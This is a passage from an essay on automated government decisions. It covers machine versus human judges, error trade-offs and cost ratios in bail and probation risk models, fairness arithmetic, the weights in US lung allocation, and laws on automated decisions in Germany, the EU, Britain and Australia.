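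Bail and parole decisions mostly involve forecasts, while Robodebt concerned past earnings. Its averaging would have produced the same debt for an honest casual worker as for someone who had hidden steady earnings of the same total. Huq does not think the laptop example supports a general right to a human decision, partly because deterring cheats is the state's interest, not the individual's. But the honest person who pays the fine surely has her own complaint.

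*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a test, based on individualisation, uncertainty and harm, that also covers forecasts. Under this test, a decision to jail someone would need a lot of individual attention, especially if the program was unsure about him, while a film recommendation would need very little. That attention need not come from a human, since a model that read the whole file might do better on the test than an official who had only five minutes.

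### The syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) assumes the machine is perfectly accurate and still objects to it. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write. He also imagines a Martian who predicts the same document from the positions of particles and the forces between them.

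The Martian and the monster both conclude that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only tell him that the particles were arranged so that a court printer would have printed this result. The monster can only tell him that some patterns of letters tend to go with others. Neither answer attempts to show that Tom owes the money. A human judge's justification might be bad, but it would at least attempt to show this. If she could only say that she had missed lunch, Tom could reasonably refuse to take her decision seriously.

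Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that an AI that works by finding correlations or causes cannot be a proper judge, however good it becomes, because a desirable legal system requires the right result for the right kind of reason. Working this way would not disqualify a replacement for an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist relies on correlations too.

One reply is that the monster predicts the whole document, including the judge's reasons. Tom can read them, look for faults and appeal, just as he could if she had written them. His complaint must then be that these reasons did not produce the decision. But a human judge's stated reasons may not have produced hers either, as the war-crimes experiment shows with the sympathy that went unmentioned in the judges' reasons. It is hard to say what Tom has lost if the written reasons justify the result, and reasons that fail to justify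 it would be no better if a human had written them.

A human judge can also be described as nothing but particles or brain cells, but that doesn't show that she has no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi deals with this by stipulating that the monster can only find patterns in text. That is fair in a thought experiment, but it leaves open whether a real language model that weighs a rule against someone's hardship is doing more than finding patterns.

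The argument is strongest when a decision requires normative judgement, as Tom's case does. Estimating the defendant's chance of offending is more like the economist's forecast. If the legislature debated the cost ratio in public and chose it for good reasons, the program only has to estimate that chance. Huq makes a similar distinction, although he defends machine decisions. He thinks machines are unsuited to questions with an ethical component, which would exclude them from much of what courts do. On this view, a program could decide bail only if the legislature had already settled all the ethical questions, including what to do about the defendant's small daughter.

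### How well do people govern?

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that machines should be compared with the officials a government actually has. They give two examples of poor human decisions. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after tired managers under pressure agreed to launch it in cold weather. President Kennedy and his advisers asked few questions about the risks before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented either disaster. These examples are poor evidence for automating benefit claims, because both were unusual decisions with few similar cases to learn from.

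Coglianese and Lai's routine examples are more relevant. Officials who decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration reach markedly different results from one another, and judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. They also cite research suggesting that machine learning could help inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules.

Huq adds the example of federal sentencing in the United States, where human judgement replaced a simple formula. Sentencing guidelines bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Some differences between judges may be acceptable, but racial disparities between similar defendants are much harder to justify.

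Huq also questions whether meeting an official is good for a person's dignity. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her. He suggests that applying for welfare through a machine might be less humiliating, and mentions an online therapy program that people find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

Huq ends by proposing a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" wherever machines are suitable. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. "Well-calibrated" here has a broader meaning than the statistical calibration that a court needs when it applies a threshold. Huq leaves most of the details for later work, and he accepts that many of the tools governments used at the time were highly flawed. A claimant who gave up her hearing in exchange for this right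 might therefore find that her government had not yet built a tool that satisfied it.

### Who pays for the extra mistakes?

Suppose that officials wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 eligible claimants, and a program would wrongly refuse 40. If officials decide, 20 more eligible people go without the benefit. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, so each claimant gives up a 2% chance of the money. If the benefit is worth $6,000 a year, each claimant loses $120 a year on average. Many people might pay $120 to have a person consider their case, and a decision theorist can count that wish as part of the value of the outcome. But the whole loss falls on 20 people, who each go without $6,000 that they needed because they had little else.

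In bail cases, defendants get the human decision, but much of the harm from its lower accuracy falls on the victims of extra crimes, who get nothing in return.

The same thing can happen when no individual is asking for a hearing. Flint, Michigan, had a machine learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave it up in 2018 under pressure from the community, and the people who then chose the pipes were far less successful at finding defective ones. As a result, some households' bad pipes stayed in the ground for longer.

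A government could let the machine decide and have people review the results, but Huq thinks this may also add errors. Reviewers reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and people with more money or education are more likely to appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved, and get the grades raised.

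In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng propose a rule that avoids part of this problem. The program may approve a claim by itself, but a person reviews every refusal, so a claimant does not have to know how to appeal.

Whether reviewing refusals helps depends on how the government counts errors. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 are eligible. The program wrongly refuses 40 of the 800 and wrongly pays 10 of the other 200. Reviewers then check all 230 refusals and reverse half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the correct ones.

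| | Program alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong payments | 10 | 48 |
| All errors | 50 | 68 |
| Harm, if a wrong refusal is five times as bad | 210 | 148 |

The review increases the number of errors, as Huq fears, but it reduces the harm. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, it is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrong payment. Huq points out that wrong payments also hurt people, because the money could have gone to someone in need. If the budget is fixed, as it was in South Africa, each wrong payment may leave an eligible person without one. The two errors would then be about equally bad, and the review would do more harm than good.

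### What people say they want

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people weigh speed and accuracy when choosing between human and AI decisions. It reports three experiments with 3,249 people. In one, 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity compared public servants who take eight weeks to decide a benefit claim with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5% to 30% more claims. Among the 506 who answered for themselves, saving a week made up for an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful rejections. People receiving benefits were less willing to use the program, with answers averaging 5.9 points lower on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

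Another experiment involved 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit there for people on low incomes. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the officials, the average answer was 45.4, where 50 would mean no preference. This is a small preference for humans (0.16 standard deviations). Participants would accept a rise of 5 percentage points in wrongful rejections to get decisions a week sooner. Claimants were again less willing than other participants to use the program, by 5.7 points. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference.

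The third was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, so researchers can work out how much each one matters. Here, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the waiting time made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, and claimants 11 points. Raising wrongful rejections by half made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it, and claimants 58 points. Both groups cared much more about accuracy than speed, and claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

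None of these experiments included a program that made fewer mistakes than the officials, so they cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision. People only weakly preferred a human decision when the program performed as well as the officials, which suggests that many would accept a clearly better program, but Dong and colleagues did not ask them about one.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Compared with a description of human officials at work, one that stressed the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also strengthened people's feeling of having lost control, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

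Other versions added a paragraph about dependence on AI, the difficulty of challenging its decisions, or its lack of transparency. Trust then fell below its level for human officials. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and between 66% and 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI. The added paragraphs did not mention the risks of leaving the same decisions to officials, so a more balanced description might have had a smaller effect.

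Older studies also suggest that people mind AI less in some roles than in others. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) found more concern about algorithms in criminal justice and social services than in transport, especially among marginalised groups. Only 8% of residents had heard of any algorithms their local governments used. In Germany, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) compared politicians who decide alone, an algorithm that decides alone, and politicians who pass an algorithm's proposals. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people saw the algorithm as illegitimate when it decided alone, but more acceptable when it supported human decision-makers. The experiment covered political decisions, and people might feel differently about algorithms that process tax returns.

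Such preferences give a government practical reasons to keep people involved. Claimants who distrust automated decisions may not apply for money they are entitled to. A wish to deal with a person also counts for something in itself, just as a wish for a shorter queue does. But a survey cannot show that anyone is owed a human decision, because Tasioulas's objections to relying on preferences apply here too. A majority's preference for human judges also cannot justify the extra harm that less accurate decisions cause to people who never agreed to bear it.

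It also matters whose preferences a government counts. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, where Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Most voters don't claim benefits, so an agency that follows average opinion could misjudge what claimants want, even if everyone means well. The results also count against Huq's suggestion that welfare applicants would find a machine less humiliating, since claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to accept the program in both experiments that offered a human alternative.

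If each claimant could choose between an official and a program, the people who wanted a human decision would bear most of its disadvantages. Bail defendants could not have the same choice, because other people would bear much of the risk. Even for benefits, the choice would be of little use to someone who had run out of money for food if the program produced a decision within a week and the official took eight weeks.

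## How can the values inside an automated decision be stated?

When a county adopts a program for its bail hearings, someone has to decide what the program predicts, how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and whether it is acceptable for errors to fall more heavily on one group than another. None of these decisions can be derived from data. Engineers often make them by accepting a default setting, so a government that wants to defend its system in public may first have to find out which values it contains.

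### What the program predicts

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. Each officer supervised 150 to 200 people, most of whom got little more than a monthly appointment. The department wanted to find the few most likely to kill and give them closer supervision and more help. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the model, which predicted whether prosecutors would charge a person with murder or attempted murder within two years.

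That definition contains several judgements. The researchers included attempted murders because whether a gunshot victim dies depends largely on luck and medical care. They used charges instead of convictions because witnesses in murder cases are often too frightened to testify. Prosecutors sometimes charge innocent people, but this matters less in deciding how often someone sees a probation officer than it would at a trial.

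The department never used this model on new cases. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, explain that it put people who went on to commit rape or armed robbery in the same low category as people who committed no crime. In the version it began using in 2009, the department widened "high risk" to cover aggravated assault, robbery and sexual crimes. It could have added burglary, or looked five years ahead instead of two, but either change would have made the high-risk group too large for its officers to handle. What counted as "high risk" in Philadelphia therefore depended partly on how many officers the department had.

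An outcome can also look neutral and still favour one group. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

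People sometimes agree on an aim only because they have not spelled it out. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for governments in five countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*. One of their examples is a police department that wants to treat all crime equally. This could mean sending officers wherever they will make the most arrests, or making sure that police are as likely to respond to a crime in a quiet area as in a dangerous one. Engineers can build a model for either aim if somebody tells them which one is meant.

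### The threshold rule in reverse

The threshold rule for bail can also be used to infer values from a threshold. If a court detains everyone whose risk is above *t*, its decisions fit the rule only if a missed offence is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless detention. With a threshold of 20%, a missed offence counts as four times as bad (0.8/0.2). Officials who choose a threshold are therefore in effect weighing liberty against safety, even if they say they would never do so.

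Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of threshold as normative, and ask whether it should be lower for violent crimes. A court that detained people above a 5% risk of violence or a 33% risk of theft would treat a missed violent offence as 19 times as bad as a needless detention, and a missed theft as twice as bad. Voters could argue about a policy stated in these terms.

The calculation assumes that the court's decision prevents the offence. If cash bail or supervision prevents only half of the offences that would otherwise happen, the implied ratio at least doubles, because the court imposes the same needless restrictions for half the benefit. A threshold of 20% would then imply a ratio of at least 8. The assumption matters in places like Dane County, where bail seemed to change few people's behaviour.

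### Philadelphia's ten to one

Before building the murder model, the statistician Richard Berk and his colleagues asked the department's officials how much worse it would be to miss a future killer than to flag someone who would not kill. The officials weren't very worried about false alarms, which would mainly mean giving extra services to people who might well commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials broadly agreed on ten to one.

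The model needed the officials' ratio because murder is rare. Of the 30,000 people whose records the researchers used to build it, 322 (about 1%) were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was right about 99% of the time but flagged only two people and missed 321 of the 322. Its usual cut-off treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, so a forecast made without the officials' ratio would still have included a value judgement.

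The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random sample of past cases. They adjusted the share of killers in these samples until the forest made roughly ten false alarms for every killer it missed. The final forest made 1,764 false alarms, missed 185 killers and correctly flagged the other 137. About 7% of the people it flagged later faced a charge, compared with 1% of everyone under supervision. Using ratios from seven to twelve false alarms per miss did not change the results enough to concern the officials.

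"Ten to one" can describe either how bad the errors are or how many there are. The officials were asked how bad each kind of error was, but the researchers matched their answer to the number of errors of each kind the model made. If missing a killer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rule is to flag people whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. The average risk of those flagged should then also be above 9%. It was 7%, so the model must have flagged some people at 7% or less, which makes sense only if a missed killer is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials might have accepted a ratio of 13 to one, but in other data the gap could be much larger. An agency that publishes a ratio should say whether it compares the harm of the errors or their numbers.

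The model that the department put into use departed further from the officials' first answer. According to Barnes and Hyatt, its leaders again began with ten to one. With the wider definition of serious crime, this put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could manage, since it could closely supervise at most about 15% of its cases. The researchers and officials rebuilt the model several times until the group was small enough. The version that went into use in November 2011 classed 15.7% of the cases as high-risk and produced 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses, or 2.6 false alarms for each miss.

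An article from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, reports that the city department "decided on" a ratio of 2.6. The ratio came mostly from a shortage of staff, although "decided on" makes it sound like a moral judgement. A shortage can be a good reason to lower the ratio, because an officer who is watching a harmless person cannot watch a dangerous one, and the officials may have overlooked this when they gave a ratio of ten. But if the department can closely supervise only 15% of its cases, it should choose the riskiest 15% whatever the ratio is. The size of the staff then matters most, and that is for whoever sets the city's budget to decide. Publishing both ratios would at least show voters that the officials had wanted to be more cautious than their resources allowed.

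### From a risk score to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, keeps its predictions separate from local policy. The same risk factors produce the same scores everywhere, and a formula called the decision-making framework then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that this formula also accounts for the jurisdiction's resources and how much misconduct it will tolerate. The framework typically includes a grid with the six levels of risk for missing court along one side and the six for a new offence along the other, and local officials decide what goes in each square.

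Suppose a woman scores 3 for risk of missing court and 4 for risk of a new offence. Using its own grid, one county might recommend release with a signature for those scores, while the next might recommend cash bail. Her forecast is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from policy. A judge who sees only "cash bail" on a printout may mistake the recommendation for a scientific finding.

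A grid makes a county's policy easy to read but does not contain a cost ratio, though the county could work one out from its records. If 30% of the people in a square commit a new offence when the court releases them without bail, recommending cash bail for that square implies a ratio of at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If another square with the same recommendation has a rate of 10%, the ratio there is at least 9. Officials who found both on one grid would have to explain why they were more cautious about the second group, or change one of the squares.

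### Equal errors for two groups

A single cost ratio for everybody may still seem unfair if one group suffers more of the errors. Suppose a tool covers 600 people from the east of a city, half of whom would offend if released, and 600 from the west, a quarter of whom would. In both groups, its *precision*, the share of flagged people who would offend, is 60%, and its *miss rate*, the share of would-be offenders it fails to flag, is 30%. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) shows how to calculate such measures from the numbers of people a tool flags rightly, flags wrongly, clears rightly and clears wrongly.

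| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 210 | 105 |
| Would not offend | 300 | 450 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 16% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless people whom the tool flags. It is three times as high in the east, although the tool is equally precise and misses the same share of offenders in both places.

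This follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of a group who would offend, *q* the precision and *m* the miss rate. The tool correctly flags *b*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the harmless share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × (1 − *m*)

If *q* and *m* are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can differ only because of *b*/(1 − *b*), which is 1 in the east and 1/3 in the west. They are equal only if the groups offend at the same rate, or if the tool never flags a harmless person. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, after a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica had found that in Broward County, Florida, 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high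 score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company replied that the score was about equally precise for both groups, but the score could not have both equal precision and equal false positive rates.

Suppose the city in the example requires the same false positive rate in the east as in the west, and keeps the precision at 60%. The tool could then flag only 47 harmless people and 70 offenders in the east, so it would miss 230 of the 300 offenders there instead of 90. If offenders in the east mostly commit crimes against their neighbours, the east would have fewer needless detentions but more victims of crime.

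The city could also give the two groups different thresholds, say 50% in the east and 20% in the west. These imply cost ratios of 1 and 4, so the city would be treating a needless detention in the east as four times as bad, relative to a missed offence, as one in the west. That might be defensible if police arrest people in the east for things they overlook in the west, since a 50% risk estimate in the east would then be too high. But correcting the estimate would be more direct, and American law would make separate thresholds for racial groups very hard to defend.

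Leaving a characteristic out of the model doesn't remove the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk, and that age, which most tools include, is correlated with race in American criminal records. One contractor whom Veale and colleagues interviewed had built a model for a police force to predict knife crime by gang members. He built versions with and without the sensitive characteristics, showed the police how much accuracy each characteristic added, and let them choose. This didn't make the choice easier, but the people responsible for the policy made it knowing the trade-off.

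### Weights for a lung

The American system for allocating donated lungs may be the most thorough public attempt to put numbers on competing values. Before 2023, the rules sorted patients into 36 classes by factors including distance from the donor and blood type, then ranked them within each class. A desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much healthier one at 249. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, replaced the classes with a single score for each patient.

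The network first commissioned a study of the values implied by the old rules. Researchers looked at how the rules had ranked past patients and worked out which weights would produce similar rankings. For lungs from adult donors, distance got 81% of the weight, and medical need and benefit together got 10%. But Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, warns that the 81% depends on the scale used for distance, which compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over realistic distances the figure would be much lower, though distance would still matter most.

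The network then used a method called the analytic hierarchy process to ask people what the weights should be. Participants compared two attributes at a time and rated how much more important one was, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely). Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as being hard to match and six times as important as distance, and rates being hard to match as three times as important as distance. The weights are then in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. Most people's answers are less consistent than this, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best.

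The 196 participants chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Hospital professionals made up 44% of them, and patients and their families 31%. They spent an average of eight minutes on about 16 comparisons, or half a minute on each. Some patients and hospital staff gave extreme answers in each direction when choosing between the most urgent patients and those likely to live longest afterwards, so the moderate average hid strong disagreement. Alcorn told the committee in charge of lung policy not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll. He also presented results that gave six groups of participants equal weight so that hospital staff would not dominate, though whether to count people or groups equally is also a choice about values.

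The committee used the public's weights to design ten scenarios, rather than adopting them directly, and had researchers simulate who would get lungs and who would die waiting in each. It also began counting survival over five years after a transplant instead of one, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short. Researchers at MIT showed that raising the weight for children above 30% would not help children any further. The final weights match one of the simulated scenarios.

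| Attribute | Implied by old rules | Public exercise | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age (under 18) | 4%, favouring adults | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
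| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network, said it wanted to distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones. In the row for being hard to match, for example, doctors can measure what share of donors a patient could accept lungs from, given the patient's blood type, antibodies and height. How much priority the patient should get for being hard to match is an ethical question.

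Even so, the percentages do not show much about the trade-offs. Before the committee repeated the exercise in October 2020, its members discussed what OPTN (2020) calls "exchange rates". OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives formulas from which some of these can be calculated. Having donated an organ is worth as much as one extra year of expected survival in the five years after the transplant. Being under 18 is worth 20 points. If a 15-year-old would certainly survive the coming year without a transplant, an otherwise identical adult would match her score only if he could expect to live about 24 days without one. People may disagree about whether that is right, but it is easier to judge than "20%".

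The second of these rates depends on the weights and also on the shape of a curve, a choice that people would miss if they debated only the 25% weight for urgency. A patient who can expect to live for half the coming year gets only about 4 of the 25 urgency points, because the formula reserves most of them for people close to death.

### Changing the weights

The network has revised the score twice since it came into use in March 2023. In September 2023 it changed the points for blood type to improve access for people with type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. The second change was far more controversial. Organisations that place organs had increasingly been offering lungs to patients out of order, and in November 2025 the network's board voted to give more weight to distance, hoping that these organisations would follow a simpler ranking. The board used an emergency procedure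 and did not ask for public comments first. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapses after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

According to the official summary, the board raised the weight for distance from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights proportionally. But it also changed the curve that converts distance into points. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 more points than one 1,000 miles away, who could make up the difference with three months of extra expected survival after the transplant. Under the new formulas, the difference is 9 points, or almost two years of expected survival. A reader who saw only the percentages would not have guessed this effect, which is largest over these distances and much smaller within 400 miles.

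The lung committee had unanimously advised against changing the weight for distance until it knew why people were skipping the list. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, quotes the committee's worry about patients who already have trouble getting lungs, such as short people. The foundation adds that skipping had already become less common. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, reports that committee members feared more of the patients in most urgent need would die waiting.

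Publishing the weights made this argument possible because patients and their relatives could object to the loss of five specific points. Few people can have known that the old rules gave distance a weight of 81%. But a board still overrode the result of the careful 2020 consultation in one meeting. The published weights determine who gets a lung only if the people who place organs follow the list.

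### Should politicians have to be precise?

The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argued in *Science* in 2020 that machine learning will push governments to be more open about values and trade-offs that used to stay hidden. Somebody has to specify what such a system optimises, and if the public also demands an explanation of the system's decisions, policy-makers will have to be more explicit about their objectives. Coyle and Weller think this may require a public debate about how much weight each objective should get.

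The Philadelphia case partly supports their argument, since the officials put a number on a missed murder only because the researchers needed one. But an engineer could have accepted the software's default settings, which would have given the errors equal weight, without asking anybody. Machine learning requires someone to choose an objective, but whether that person is a policy-maker and whether the public hears about the choice depend on the government.

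Politicians may also have reason not to state their values explicitly. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has since defended "incompletely theorized agreements" in law. The American bail statute, for example, lists factors without weighting them, so a legislator who thinks a missed offence is twice as bad as a needless detention and one who thinks it is twenty times as bad can both vote for it. If the bill had to include a ratio, they might never agree, and an older law that both considered worse would remain in force.

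Such vagueness harms defendants because it moves the disagreement from the legislature to the courtroom, where each judge applies her own ratio. That may be tolerable when the judge hears the case and has to give reasons. A program, however, needs an exact ratio. If the legislature doesn't specify one, an engineer or a supplier will, and the compromise the legislators thought they had made is lost, even though their agreement stands.

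In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) accept that developers must deal with vague values but deny that a numerical threshold can settle them. They discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched some of them to arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides also disagreed about whom the system ought to protect. They recommend giving the people affected ways to dissent while developers design, train and use a system. This is sensible, but the software still needs a threshold at any given moment, and people can dissent from it more effectively if they know what it is.

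Stated weights can also look more exact than they are. The current lung policy gives urgency 23.6111% of the points, a figure reached by cutting 25% to make room for five more points for distance. A committee chose the 25% by judgement, informed by simulations and by people who spent half a minute on each question. Berk and colleagues handled this better by trying a range of ratios and checking whether the officials would object to the results. An agency can do the same, and publish the cases in which the decision depends on the ratio chosen from the range.

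A more practical objection is that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals settled claims that doctors had moved patients up the liver waiting list by putting them in intensive care or exaggerating how ill they were. By then the network had stopped giving priority to patients in intensive care and was ranking most patients by blood tests, which are harder to manipulate. The lung score still includes how far a patient can walk in six minutes. But this distance counts towards both urgency and expected survival after the transplant, so a patient who walked slowly on purpose might gain points for urgency but lose points for survival.

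Keeping the score secret would be a poor solution for organ allocation, because experienced hospitals would work it out anyway and their patients would gain at the expense of other hospitals' patients. Secrecy makes more sense for tax audits, where publishing the warning signs would help people cheat. But a tax office could still publish how many honest people it is prepared to audit for each cheat it catches.

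## How can a government decide openly what to delegate?

The board that allocates lungs publishes its weights, so patients can see how the formula ranks them. But an agency has to decide whether a program should make the decision before it chooses any weights. Governments often make this choice without announcing it, such as by buying software that lets officials only confirm its result. Several legislatures have instead specified in law which decisions a machine may make, and these laws protect different things.

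### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *margin of assessment*. An official with discretion chooses what to do once the facts are clear. An official with a margin of assessment decides whether the facts fit a vague legal term, and the courts largely accept her answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds bad fruit in a shop. She uses judgement to decide that it is "rotten", and discretion to choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publicising the case in the local newspaper.

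A person must clearly still choose the penalty, but may not have to decide whether something is "rotten", because German courts seldom grant officials a margin of assessment and usually decide for themselves what a vague term covers. A legislature could therefore let a machine apply such a term, even though applying it also takes judgement. The South African dispute over whether a brother's gift was "income" was about a term of this kind, so a rule like Germany's might not have prevented it.

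Covilla reports two criticisms from German scholars. The first is that the law already accepts some decisions that nobody makes, as when an authority's silence counts as consent. But such silence grants the application, while an automated decision can also reject it. The second is that the section keeps machines out of discretionary cases even where they could help analyse complicated facts. This seems overstated, since the section covers only fully automated decisions, and an official may still use a machine's analysis before she decides.

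The section also leaves out taxes and social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. The social code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports but the automatic procedure would miss. Germany's rule for benefits, where there are far more cases, is therefore looser, but it would have required somebody to take account of the gift from the brother.

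### Data protection in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them, whatever kind of power the official has. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore exempt its own agencies by passing a law, so the main protection for public decisions may be that ministers have to ask parliament first.

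Britain replaced this article in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by machine without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. While the bill was before Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it removed the existing right for all decisions except those using "special category" data, which includes data about health, religion and ethnic origin. Under Article 22B, an agency automating a decision based on such data needs either the person's explicit consent, or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

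Article 22C sets the safeguards for the automated decisions that Britain now permits. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The new rule mostly offers a remedy after a decision, whereas the old one restricted automation beforehand. A later remedy suits a motorist who can dispute a fine before paying, but it is less useful to a tenant whose benefit stops by mistake, because he may miss his rent before anyone looks at his case.

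### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not reserve any class of discretionary decision for officials. The uses it lists as high-risk include access to public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and reject or reverse its output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

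The Act originally required these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing.

Even then, the duty will not cover every harmful program. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was probably software of this kind.

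### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia consider one consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, the government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. It consulted the public about a framework at the end of 2024 and, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI* (2026), listed one alongside its AI safety priorities in July 2026. But it had not produced a law by 7 September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. The bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements and would require staff to be able to override high-risk systems (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

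In the meantime, parliament has authorised automation one statute at a time. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, a machine may make a decision under a statute only if legislation expressly allows it. Under the guidance, departments should get legal advice before automating anything that takes judgement, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. The law must also name an office-holder, often the minister or the head of the agency, whom it treats as having made each automated decision.

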